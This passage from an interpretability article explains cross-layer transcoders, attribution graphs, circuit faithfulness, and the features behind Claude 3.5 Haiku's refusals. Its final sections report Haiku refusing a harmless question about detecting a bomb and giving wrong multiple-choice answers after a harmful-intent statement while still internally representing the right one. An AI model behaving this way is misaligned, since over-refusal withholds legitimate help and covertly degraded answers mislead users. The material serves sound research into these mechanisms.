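Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that the source writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector, and $J_\ell$ is the fixed linear map that carries information from layer $\ell$ to the target, through the frozen attention heads and along the residual stream. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write the target's value before its threshold as the sum of its incoming edges:

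$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a model has features for agreement in layer 2, pressure in layer 3 and consent in layer 5. The agreement feature writes to layers 2, 3 and 4 on the way, and these writes contribute 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 to its effective weight on consent, for a total of 0.5. The pressure feature writes to layers 3 and 4, which contribute −0.4 and −0.2, for a total of −0.6. On a text where agreement has an activation of 4 and pressure an activation of 1,

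$$h_{\text{consent}} = 4 \times 0.5 + 1 \times (-0.6) = 2.0 - 0.6 = 1.4.$$

The graph has an edge of +2.0 from the agreement feature to the consent feature and one of −0.6 from the pressure feature. If nothing else contributes and the consent feature's threshold is 1, the feature is active with strength 1.4. If the pressure feature's activation were 2, the sum would be 0.8, and the consent feature would be inactive.

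These weights are specific to one prompt, and the same features could have different weights in another. If the patient agrees in one sentence and the consent feature activates in a later one, for example, the effective weight depends partly on how strongly the attention heads connected the two sentences.

### Why some combinations need an extra step

Because contributions add up, a single feature cannot respond to every combination of earlier features. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It is why no single neuron in the second section could pick out the surgeries with exactly one defect in the patient's agreement.

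The same limit applies to addition. A feature computed directly from the two numbers that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so the model needs intermediate features to detect a sum of 5.

Ameisen and colleagues found such intermediate features in Haiku when it added 36 and 59. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activated a feature for that pair of digits, which activated one for sums ending in 5. A parallel path estimated that the sum was near 92, and the two paths together gave 95. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, so the ones digit changed while the estimate of the size remained.

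### Building and simplifying a graph

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. A feature that is active at two tokens gets two nodes. One backward pass through the frozen model finds all the edges into a given node, without testing the sources one by one.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a linear probe's score for a concept, rather than an output token, back through CLT features. This works better for consent because a model may use the concept without writing the word.

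Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that those entering each node sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence of each node on every other is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I,$$

where $N^k$ covers the paths of $k$ steps. By default they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

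In the consent example, taking absolute values and normalizing turns the edges of 2.0 and −0.6 into shares of 77% and 23%. If the consent feature supplies half of the output's input, agreement has an influence of about 0.38 on the output through that feature, and pressure has about 0.12. Because absolute values drop the signs, a feature that opposes the output can remain after pruning as easily as one that supports it. An auditor has to check the signs of the original edges to tell them apart.

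Ameisen and colleagues then group features with similar roles into supernodes by hand. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG)", three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers put all three into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters here. The simplified graph runs from the words to features for saying their initials, and from these to features for saying "DA" and "DAG".

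Grouping features is partly a matter of judgement, and the groups chosen for one prompt may not fit another. Across twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve, although many looked like "say 'during'" features on individual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic clustering method that covered all their cases, though *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed an automatic method based on probe prompts.

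### Testing a graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so conclusions drawn from it about the original model are hypotheses. Researchers test them by changing features in the original model and observing the effects. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use constrained patching. They recalculate the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer as if a feature had a different strength, hold those outputs fixed, and let the later layers run normally.

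Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment, in which a model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas, using Google's Gemma 2 (2B) and a CLT of 2.5 million features. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. Such large changes are common, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect they are necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism. The experiment shows that these features can control the answer, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute at their normal strength.

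Some experiments that appear to confirm a graph are also almost guaranteed to succeed. Suppose a graph shows that an agreement feature activates a consent feature, which makes the model approve a surgery. Suppressing the agreement feature will almost certainly weaken the consent feature because, with attention frozen, the experiment applies the same linear effect that defines the edge between them. Testing whether approval becomes less likely is more informative, so Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the model's output as the most important evidence.

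On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared each feature's influence on later features in the graph with the effect of switching it off. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is encouraging, but part of it comes from near-automatic direct effects.

### From one prompt to many

An auditor can use CLT weights to partly identify which features produce the concept of consent in general, not only in one text. For a direct path through the residual stream, the weight $V_{st}$ from a source feature to a target feature is the same on every prompt. It is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers in between.

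Many of these weights never matter, however. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. In the research model, many of the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game were to unrelated features. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by taking into account how often the features are active together:

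$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large body of text. The formula combines causal influence with a little of the information in a formal context, namely which cases two features share. It removed many of the unrelated connections to the game feature, but it handles inhibition badly. If strong pressure always switches the consent feature off, the pressure and consent features are never active together, so their score is zero even if the connection is important.

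### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify precisely. Their published examples come from those successful cases.

Some of the failures involve attention. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. Similarly, if a threat appears three sentences before a signature, recognizing the lack of consent may depend mainly on the model connecting the two, and a graph with frozen attention doesn't explain how the model makes that connection.

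Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features. In the worked example, raising the pressure activation to 2 pushed the consent feature below its threshold, so the graph would omit both the feature and the negative edge that explains why it is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues look for such features by comparing prompts. For example, they compared questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", and found "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To find out why a model did not recognise consent in a text, an auditor would need to compare it with a similar text in which the model did.

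Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling of a request for malware and gave it to Haiku, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Haiku refused, but the researchers couldn't trace the features behind the refusal back to the text.

### Tracing attention through features

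Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. An attention head scores each pair of tokens by comparing a query, computed at the token that receives information, with a key, computed at the token that might supply it. The score is

$$x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual-stream vectors at the two tokens, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for that head. An SAE writes each vector as a sum of features plus a remainder. Multiplying out gives one term for each pair of features,

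$$q_i\, k_j\, \big(u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j\big),$$

as well as terms for the remainders and any biases. Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the strengths of feature $i$ at the first token and feature $j$ at the second, and $u_i$ and $u_j$ are their directions. With 100 active features at each token there are 10,000 pairs, which the researchers rank by size.

Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which attention heads carried each edge. An edge in a CLT graph can cross many layers, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a model with ten heads per layer, a signal crossing five layers could pass through any one head or none at each layer, giving 11⁵, or 161,051, routes. They therefore used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and keeping them linear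 was the original reason for using transcoders.

The method showed how Haiku checks the statement that a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the query made the first group of heads stop attending and the second group start, and Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". In this case, attention combined two simpler concepts into a judgement of whether they match.

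These explanations are still incomplete. Tokens compete for a head's attention, so the score for one token doesn't fully explain why the head attended to it rather than another. Kamath and colleagues found that, on a multiple-choice question, heads attended to options based on "correct answer" features, but error terms hid part of how the model had computed those features.

Another approach is to retrain the model so that there is less to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 to use far fewer attention connections. On ten graphs, explaining 90% of the attention effects required 16.1 times fewer token pairs than in the ordinary GPT-2. An auditor using this approach on a deployed model would have to show that retraining had not changed how the model handles the concept being studied.

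### Open tools and the models they cover

Anthropic has not released its CLTs, but outside researchers can now use the method on open models. Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* library finds attribution graphs, displays them and runs interventions. People can also use it without writing code on the website Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia (2026) also hosts a version from the group OpenMOSS that traces attention.

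Training a CLT now takes less compute as well. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a library and used it to train a CLT of about a million features on Llama 3.2 (1B) in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Zhuo and colleagues published the weights of their CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found that many features closely matched a single neuron of the original model. In late layers, these matching features accounted for about half of all feature activity. They argue that only these features correspond reliably to something in the original MLP, and that the others vary between training runs. Their counts support this for smaller transcoders. In one with about 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred in a second run, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. But in one with a million features,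 slightly more than half of the 22,000 that recurred did not match any neuron.

Neurons alone may sometimes be enough to trace a circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reproduced one of the CLT case studies without a transcoder. Transcoders still have an advantage for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found that the best-matching transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never was. Where a consent feature matches a neuron, an auditor can at least check it against the original weights.

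The table lists the main models for which researchers have trained transcoders on every layer. Its entries come from the *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI and the papers above.

| Model | Released | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | cross-layer |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | July 2024 | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | September 2024 | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | cross-layer, not public |
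| Gemma 3 (up to 27B) | from March 2025 | per-layer |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B to 14B) | April 2025 | per-layer, and cross-layer for the 8B base model |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | August 2025 | cross-layer |

Yang and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 (4B) combines images with text. They found that features joining a visual concept with a verbal one appeared only in the higher layers. However, they ran their interventions on the replacement model, so the results may not hold for the original model.

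As of December 2026, the newest model in the table is sixteen months old, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the subject of the most detailed case studies, is more than two years old. Each graph traces the computation behind a single next token, but newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. An auditor of such a model would need many graphs and would have to choose which of the thousands of tokens to trace.

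## Whether traced circuits show the model's own steps

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can reproduce a model's outputs while skipping steps the model takes to reach them. A traced circuit is faithful if its steps match the model's own, but CLT training rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active features. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's, and so might fail on unfamiliar inputs.

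### A network with known steps

Researchers can rarely check whether a traced circuit is correct, because nobody knows exactly how a trained model works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) avoids this problem by using a tiny network with hand-set weights. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each of the four inputs is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ.

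The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The neuron $e$ equals 1 only when $a$ is true and $b$ is false, and $f$ equals 1 only in the reverse case. So $e+f$ is 1 exactly when $a$ and $b$ differ, and $g+h$ does the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

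which equals 1 only when both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features produced the entire reconstruction by acting as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs whose answer is true, and the other four detected pairs that did not differ. Their decoders wrote the second layer's output directly.

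A single formula shows how one step can be enough:

$$\hat{i} = \sum_{s,\,t \,\in\, \{1,-1\}} \text{ReLU}\big(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\big)$$

Each of the four terms equals 1 on one of the true cases and 0 on the other 15 inputs. For example, if $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, the term with $s=t=1$ is $2+2-3=1$. The formula never uses $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$.

An ablation shows that the original network depends on the first layer's outputs. If they can't reach the second layer, the second-layer neuron receives only its offset of −1, so it never activates and the answer is never true. If the CLT's circuit were accurate, cutting this link would make no difference, because the answer would come straight from the inputs. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same 16 inputs reconstructed them equally well and did capture the second step. Its second-layer features read only from $e$, $f$,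 $g$ and $h$, and were active only when the answer was true.

### Why training favours the shortcut

The CLT's sparsity penalty rises much less when an active feature gains an extra decoder than when an extra feature activates. The penalty uses the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors, which grows slowly as decoders are added. Two vectors of length 1 have a combined length of √2, or about 1.41. If the activation and the constant inside tanh are both 1, the penalty is tanh(1), or 0.76, for a feature with one such decoder and tanh(1.41), or 0.89, for a feature with two. Writing to a second layer therefore adds 0.13 to the penalty, while activating a separate feature there would add 0.76. A TopK CLT limits only the number of active features, so an extra decoder doesn't count toward the limit.

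Shortcuts can remain practical for complicated concepts, even though shallow networks often need many more units than deep ones. To check that ten pairs of inputs all differ, the two-step design needs 21 neurons, while a lookup table with one feature per true case needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But the penalty applies only to active features, and at most one of the 1,024 would be active at a time. A CLT with millions of features has room for many such tables.

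The obvious fix is to add up the lengths of the decoder vectors separately, so that two vectors of length 1 count as 2 instead of 1.41. One researcher who tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers, and found the penalty harder to tune. The tanh may partly explain the small change, because the second decoder in the example above would now add 0.20, still far less than 0.76.

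Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would make long jumps impossible, and training would take less compute. In an 80-layer model, limiting each feature to five layers would reduce the number of layer-to-layer decoders from 3,240 to about 400. Shortcuts within those five layers would still be possible. The researchers have not tested the idea.

Per-layer transcoders have a partial safeguard against taking different steps from the model, because they must reproduce each layer's output from that layer's own input. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same algorithm. The safeguard is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which can predict a late layer's output from an early layer's state.

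Olah also shows that the safeguard can fail, using a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list independently. About 5% of the training inputs were the same list, with three 1s followed by zeros. The transcoder learned a feature for that entire list, although the network has no such feature, because the sparsity penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three.

Slightly changing the second input number affects only the second output in the original network, but in the transcoder the memorised feature makes it affect the first and third outputs too. Olah added a training term that penalises such mismatches by comparing the Jacobians of the network and the transcoder, which are tables of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. The memorised feature disappeared, although some of the remaining features were still slightly wrong.

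### Signs of skipped steps in language models

The XOR network study also looked for the same shortcut in GPT-2 small, using a CLT and per-layer transcoders trained in closely matched ways. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. Not every CLT concentrates its active features in the first layer. Zhuo and colleagues' TopK CLT used more features in one of its middle layers than in its average layer.

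They then measured which layers contributed most to the predicted token in Gemma-2-2B. The number of prompts is 60 in the text describing this test but 45 in a figure caption. Nearly all the positive contributions in the CLT graphs came from the first two layers (0 and 1), while contributions in the per-layer graphs were spread fairly evenly across layers. This comparison is less controlled than the one on GPT-2 because the two sets of Gemma transcoders came from different groups.

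Neither result proves that the CLTs skipped real steps. A CLT is meant to represent a repeated feature once, at the layer where it first appears, and this also shifts activity toward the early layers. More direct evidence of skipping would be a step that has been shown to affect the model but is missing from the CLT.

The researchers found a possible case in the MIT software licence, where Gemma-2-2B completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Using per-layer transcoders, they identified two groups of features that worked together, one for forms of "sell" and one for present-tense verbs in lists. Outside the licence, the verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls. Steering these features in the opposite direction changed "sell" to "selling", and in an invented licence it shifted the predictions toward words such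 as "publishing" and "printing".

The CLT had no counterpart to the verb features. Its graph connected a "say sell" feature mostly to features in the first two layers, which either identified particular tokens or were active on almost everything. The CLT graph suggests that the model memorised the licence, while the per-layer graph suggests that it mostly used general grammar and added a small correction. The steering results favour the grammar explanation, since the verb features changed the original model's output on unfamiliar text. But they don't show how much those features contribute at their normal strength, and the model could still have memorised this passage.

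Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a similar discrepancy. On their prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then the two kinds of feature reinforcing each other over several layers. The CLT graph showed none of this. They say that if the original model works the way the per-layer graph shows, the CLT is unfaithful here.

### Why good scores don't settle the question

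Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) usually score better than per-layer transcoders on standard measures of circuit quality, but a shortcut can raise those scores. The completeness score measures the share of input to a graph's important nodes that does not come from error terms. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error term. In example graphs from Ameisen and colleagues, the CLT and per-layer transcoders have nearly equal completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

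Most of that gap could come from path length. Ameisen and colleagues report an average path from prompt to output of 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If each step retains 80% of the influence in the first case and 78% in the second, then

$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40,$$

which is close to the reported scores. The calculation is rough, and the path lengths and scores may come from different prompts. But it shows that removing a step improves the replacement score whether or not the model takes that step. The same applies to the open CLTs from Draye and colleagues, which reach about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness.

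Shabalin and Piotrowski measured faithfulness more directly by comparing Jacobians, as Olah suggested. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match in direction, a per-layer transcoder for Gemma 3 (4B) scored only about 0.3 against the real MLP. Features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for nearly all of that score, and the remaining features reached only about 0.05 on their own. So per-layer transcoders are not a reliable standard for judging cross-layer transcoders either. But a perfect score may not be the right goal, because Olah expects superposition to blur a real network's Jacobian in ways that a good explanation should ignore.

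In a preliminary test on two open CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in its own layer (correlations of −0.59 to −0.93). They take this as a sign that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But CLTs are meant to capture features that several layers compute together, and such a feature might not resemble a single neuron even if the connections are faithful.

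### What faithfulness should require

Some researchers care about an unfaithful circuit only if it mispredicts the model on new inputs. By that standard, the shortcut in the XOR network is hard to fault. The four-term formula gives the same answer as the two-step network on the 16 training inputs, and also whenever all four inputs are between −1 and 1. The two can differ outside that range. For example, with $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the two-step network outputs 1, even though $c$ and $d$ are equal, while the formula gives 0.

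Critics have also asked why a one-layer account is wrong if it always predicts the right answer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is meant to show how the model solves the task, so correct predictions are not enough. For example, one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by long multiplication, and both will give the same outputs. The difference may not matter to someone who only needs to predict the outputs, but it matters to an auditor who wants to know what will happen if further training changes one of the steps.

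Interventions partly answer this question because they test the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Although the features came from the CLT, Haiku itself produced the answer "Sacramento", so the result did not depend entirely on the CLT.

However, a successful intervention can seem to confirm the wrong circuit. In the XOR network, a lookup feature for one of the true cases writes both the intermediate values and the final answer. Suppressing everything it writes changes the answer from true to false, as the CLT's circuit predicts. A researcher can detect the step missing from that circuit only by blocking the intermediate values while leaving the inputs alone.

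Ameisen and colleagues measured faithfulness by how closely the effects of changes in the local replacement model match those in the original model. One layer after a change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably with each further layer, and the directions matched slightly less well in larger cross-layer transcoders. A circuit with many steps between a word and an abstract concept is therefore less certain than one with a single step.

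The size of an intervention's effect can also depend more on the CLT than on the model. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku chose a rhyme before writing a line of poetry, since changing the features for the planned word altered the rhyme only when they made the change at the preceding line break. Jacopin (2026) tried this in *Planning or Improvisation?* with six open CLTs on four small models. Interventions worked only at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme. On Qwen3-0.6B, with the same target rhyme, intervening with one CLT raised the probability of the chosen word 33,860-fold, while intervening with another raised it only 5.4-fold.

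Jacopin then ran a test that needed no CLT. It replaced the entire residual stream at the line break with that of a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This suggests that the small models did not store a rhyme at the line break, and that the CLTs had not missed one.

A different approach is to explain a model using pieces of its own weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple pieces that add up to the originals. They trained the pieces so that, on any input, removing any combination of the unneeded ones should not change the output much. This discourages narrow lookup features, because many of them would interfere with the output if left in.

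Transcoders did better in the conditions they were trained for. When every replaced layer received the original model's activations, the best per-layer transcoders increased the prediction error by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the weight pieces. But the transcoders were more sensitive to a change in those conditions, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to the transcoders learning to compensate for particular errors. The weight pieces varied more between training runs than ordinary per-layer transcoder features did, and a long enough search found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal ruined the output.

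### What this means for a concept such as harm

Suppose a model determines whether someone was injured and whether they gave valid consent, then combines the two into a harm feature in a later layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could instead learn features for familiar situations, such as an assault or surgery agreed to under threat, and connect each directly to harm. Its graph would contain no consent feature, and an auditor might conclude that the model had memorised a list of harmful situations. A feature's absence from a CLT graph is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

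Even when the graph contains the named parts, an edge from the consent node to the harm node may cover several of the model's steps. The edge's weight can still be a useful estimate of how strongly consent influences harm on that prompt, but it doesn't show that the model computes harm directly from consent, or that it combines nothing else with consent along the way.

The two accounts of harm can also give different predictions for cases outside the CLT's training data. One such case is an operation on a patient who agreed while too heavily sedated to understand the question. A model with a general consent step might represent the consent as invalid and activate its harm feature, whereas a lookup table with no entry for sedation would not. An auditor could use a linear probe to find a direction for consent without relying on the CLT, then set the activation along that direction to the value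 it has when the patient agrees while alert. If the harm feature then weakens, although the text still describes sedation, that is evidence for a consent step that the CLT's graph may have left out.

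## How features for harm feed refusals and answers

Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas. It will write one for either product alone. No single word makes the request harmful, so the model has to combine several words to detect the danger. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to find out how it does this.

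### A refusal traced to its parts

Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced backward from the word "I". Features for words such as "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia" activate a group of features for the dangers of mixing cleaning products. Another group responds to the format of the conversation, in which a human asks an assistant for something. Both groups activate a "harmful request" group, which in turn activates features for an assistant refusing. Those refusal features raise the probability of "I".

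The graph also has a side branch of features for warning the user. The assistant and refusal features normally inhibit them. The researchers attribute this to training that strongly favoured the standard apology over a warning.

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. Without the danger features, both the refusal and warning features weakened, and Haiku wrote the advertisement. Without the harmful-request features, it didn't refuse immediately, but its reply read more like a public safety announcement than an advertisement. Without the features for the conversation format, it opened with a warning, which is consistent with the graph if those features help hold the warning back.

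The second result is the most informative because it shows that Haiku still represented the mixture as dangerous, and used that information in its answer, when the usual route to a refusal was blocked. But these interventions used only one prompt, and they don't show whether the danger features are inactive when a text mentions only bleach or only ammonia.

A direct question about how to make a bomb has a similar graph. Features for "bomb" and "make" jointly activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Combined with the features for a conversation, these activate the harmful-request and refusal features. At least in the graph, "making a bomb" is close to the intersection of two simpler concepts. The harmful-request features, however, have to cover bombs, cleaning products and many other dangers that have little in common.

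### Is "harmful request" a join or a sum?

Lindsey and colleagues looked beyond single prompts by using the global weights of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), adjusted for how often features are active together. They found that the inputs to a general harmful-request feature include features for assassination, criminals and blackmail. Many such inputs respond to a particular harm in any kind of text, while the general feature responds mainly to people asking an assistant for something harmful.

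Lindsey and colleagues also made graphs for 200 varied prompts from Sorry-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and these were strongly connected to one another in the global weights. The features fell loosely into several groups by meaning, so the researchers concluded that refusal is more complicated than a single yes/no classifier.

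In a concept lattice, a general concept of harm would naturally be the join of assassination, blackmail and the other particular harms. This join differs from the harmful-request feature because it must cover every case of the concepts below it, including a history book's account of an assassination, which isn't a request. It would also contain all requests if the only attribute that a blackmail request shares with the bleach advertisement is being a request.

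A weighted sum with a threshold fits better. Let $r$ be 1 if a text is a request to an assistant, and let $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ be 1 if it involves assassination, blackmail or a dangerous mixture. A unit that is active when

$$3r + h_1 + h_2 + h_3 > 3$$

responds to any request that involves at least one of the three harms. A harmless request scores exactly 3, and so does a crime novel with all three harms, so neither activates the unit. However, real features vary in strength. If the novel's assassination feature had a strength of 4, the unit would be active with no request at all.

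The graphs can't confirm that Haiku itself adds up harms in this way. With attention frozen, every CLT feature is a weighted sum with a threshold by design, so any concept traced with a CLT will look like one. A better test would be to combine two harms that are each too mild to cause a refusal. If the model refused the combination, it would be adding up the harms rather than just checking whether one of them is serious enough.

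A follow-up by Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gives some evidence against the simplest "any one harm is enough" account. Haiku answered a question about how to detect a bomb, but refused the same question when "bomb" was written with spaces between its letters. It said that it does not give advice about creating explosives, although the question did not ask for that. A "bomb" feature that feeds several harmful-request features was more active on the ordinary question that Haiku answered than on a spaced-out prompt that it refused. Something else must have contributed to the refusal, but tracing back from the earliest harmful-request features led mostly to error terms.

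Chen and Lindsey's graph of a spaced-out question about making a bomb showed that "make" contributed little to the refusal. This suggested that Haiku would also refuse if "make" were changed to "detect", and it did. In this case, the model's concept of a harmful request depended much more on the topic than on what the person wanted to do.

In other models, too, a topic feature can have more influence than any other feature on whether the model refuses. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes this happening with a "sexual content" feature on a prompt about hugging.

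### When harm changes an answer without a refusal

Harm features can also affect the model's answers when it doesn't refuse. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Haiku 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129).

Guessing would give about the same score. A model that always recognised the harmful intent and deliberately chose the wrong option would score close to zero. The harmful statement may disrupt the model's choice, or the model may reliably withhold the answer on about half the questions. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, so Goel and colleagues examined the features and attention heads involved.

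The first test was whether a harmful statement changed which answer the model represented as true. Haiku has "correct answer" features that are normally more active on the right option than on the wrong one. These features were weaker after a harmful statement, but still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. The model usually still represented the right answer as true, even when it gave the wrong one.

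Next, they checked whether a later layer was reversing the choice. In ordinary questions, certain attention heads find the correct option and carry its letter forward. If a later layer were reversing the choice, these heads would still attend more to the correct option. But the heads often attended more to the wrong one, so the interference happens earlier.

The way the heads score each option explains this. In Kamath and colleagues' terms, the query is the token where the model must produce an answer, and the key is the option. A "need an answer" feature on the query paired with a "correct answer" feature on an option raises that option's score. After a harmful statement, a refusal feature is also active on the query side. Goel and colleagues call it "refuse and redirect" because it responds to replies in which an assistant detects harm and offers an alternative. When paired with harm-detection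 features on an option, it lowers that option's score.

In one of these heads, the effect of pairing refuse-and-redirect with harm detection was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Pairing refuse-and-redirect with the correct-answer features had almost no effect. The refuse-and-redirect feature therefore steers attention away from an option because it looks harmful, not because it is correct.

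A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how this can change an answer. Let an option's score be

$$3c - 2\,q\,h,$$

where $c$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the other, $q$ is the strength of refuse-and-redirect, and $h$ is the strength of harm detection on the option. Suppose $h$ is 2 on the correct option and 0 on the wrong one. Without a harmful statement, $q=0$ and the correct option wins by 3 to 0. With one, $q=1$ and the correct option scores $3-4=-1$, so the head attends more to the wrong option.

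The formula predicts that suppressing the refuse-and-redirect feature will restore the correct answer. Steering this one feature in the negative direction did so, raising accuracy to 93%. Steering it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that the interference happens in those heads.

Making the wrong option look more harmful should also help. If its $h$ rises to 3, its score falls to −6, and the correct option wins with a score of −1. When Goel and colleagues strengthened harm detection on the wrong options, accuracy rose to 81%, although they had to steer more layers, and earlier ones.

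Setting $h$ to 0 on the correct option should restore its score to 3, but suppressing the harm-detection feature there did not consistently restore the right answer. Goel and colleagues suggest that harm detection may be spread over many features and layers, so the others still have an effect after one is suppressed. Error terms also interact with the refuse-and-redirect feature in ways the researchers haven't explained. They present the work as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting.

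An ordinary attribution graph would miss much of this mechanism because it freezes attention, and so would an audit that only counted refusals. Goel and colleagues found similar interactions when users described medical symptoms and when they asked for a fake invoice, so the same mechanism may affect other kinds of answers.

### What fine-tuning adds

Companies first pretrain models like Haiku to predict a large body of text, then fine-tune them to behave as assistants and refuse some requests. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned about many separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning connected them to general harmful-request features and to refusal. Their evidence is indirect: the features for particular harms were active mostly on text typical of pretraining, and feature dictionaries trained only on such text contained very few refusal features.

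The multiple-choice study fits this account, because the base model, which has had no fine-tuning, answered all 129 questions correctly even after the harmful statements. Goel and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning created the refuse-and-redirect mechanism or extended an existing one.

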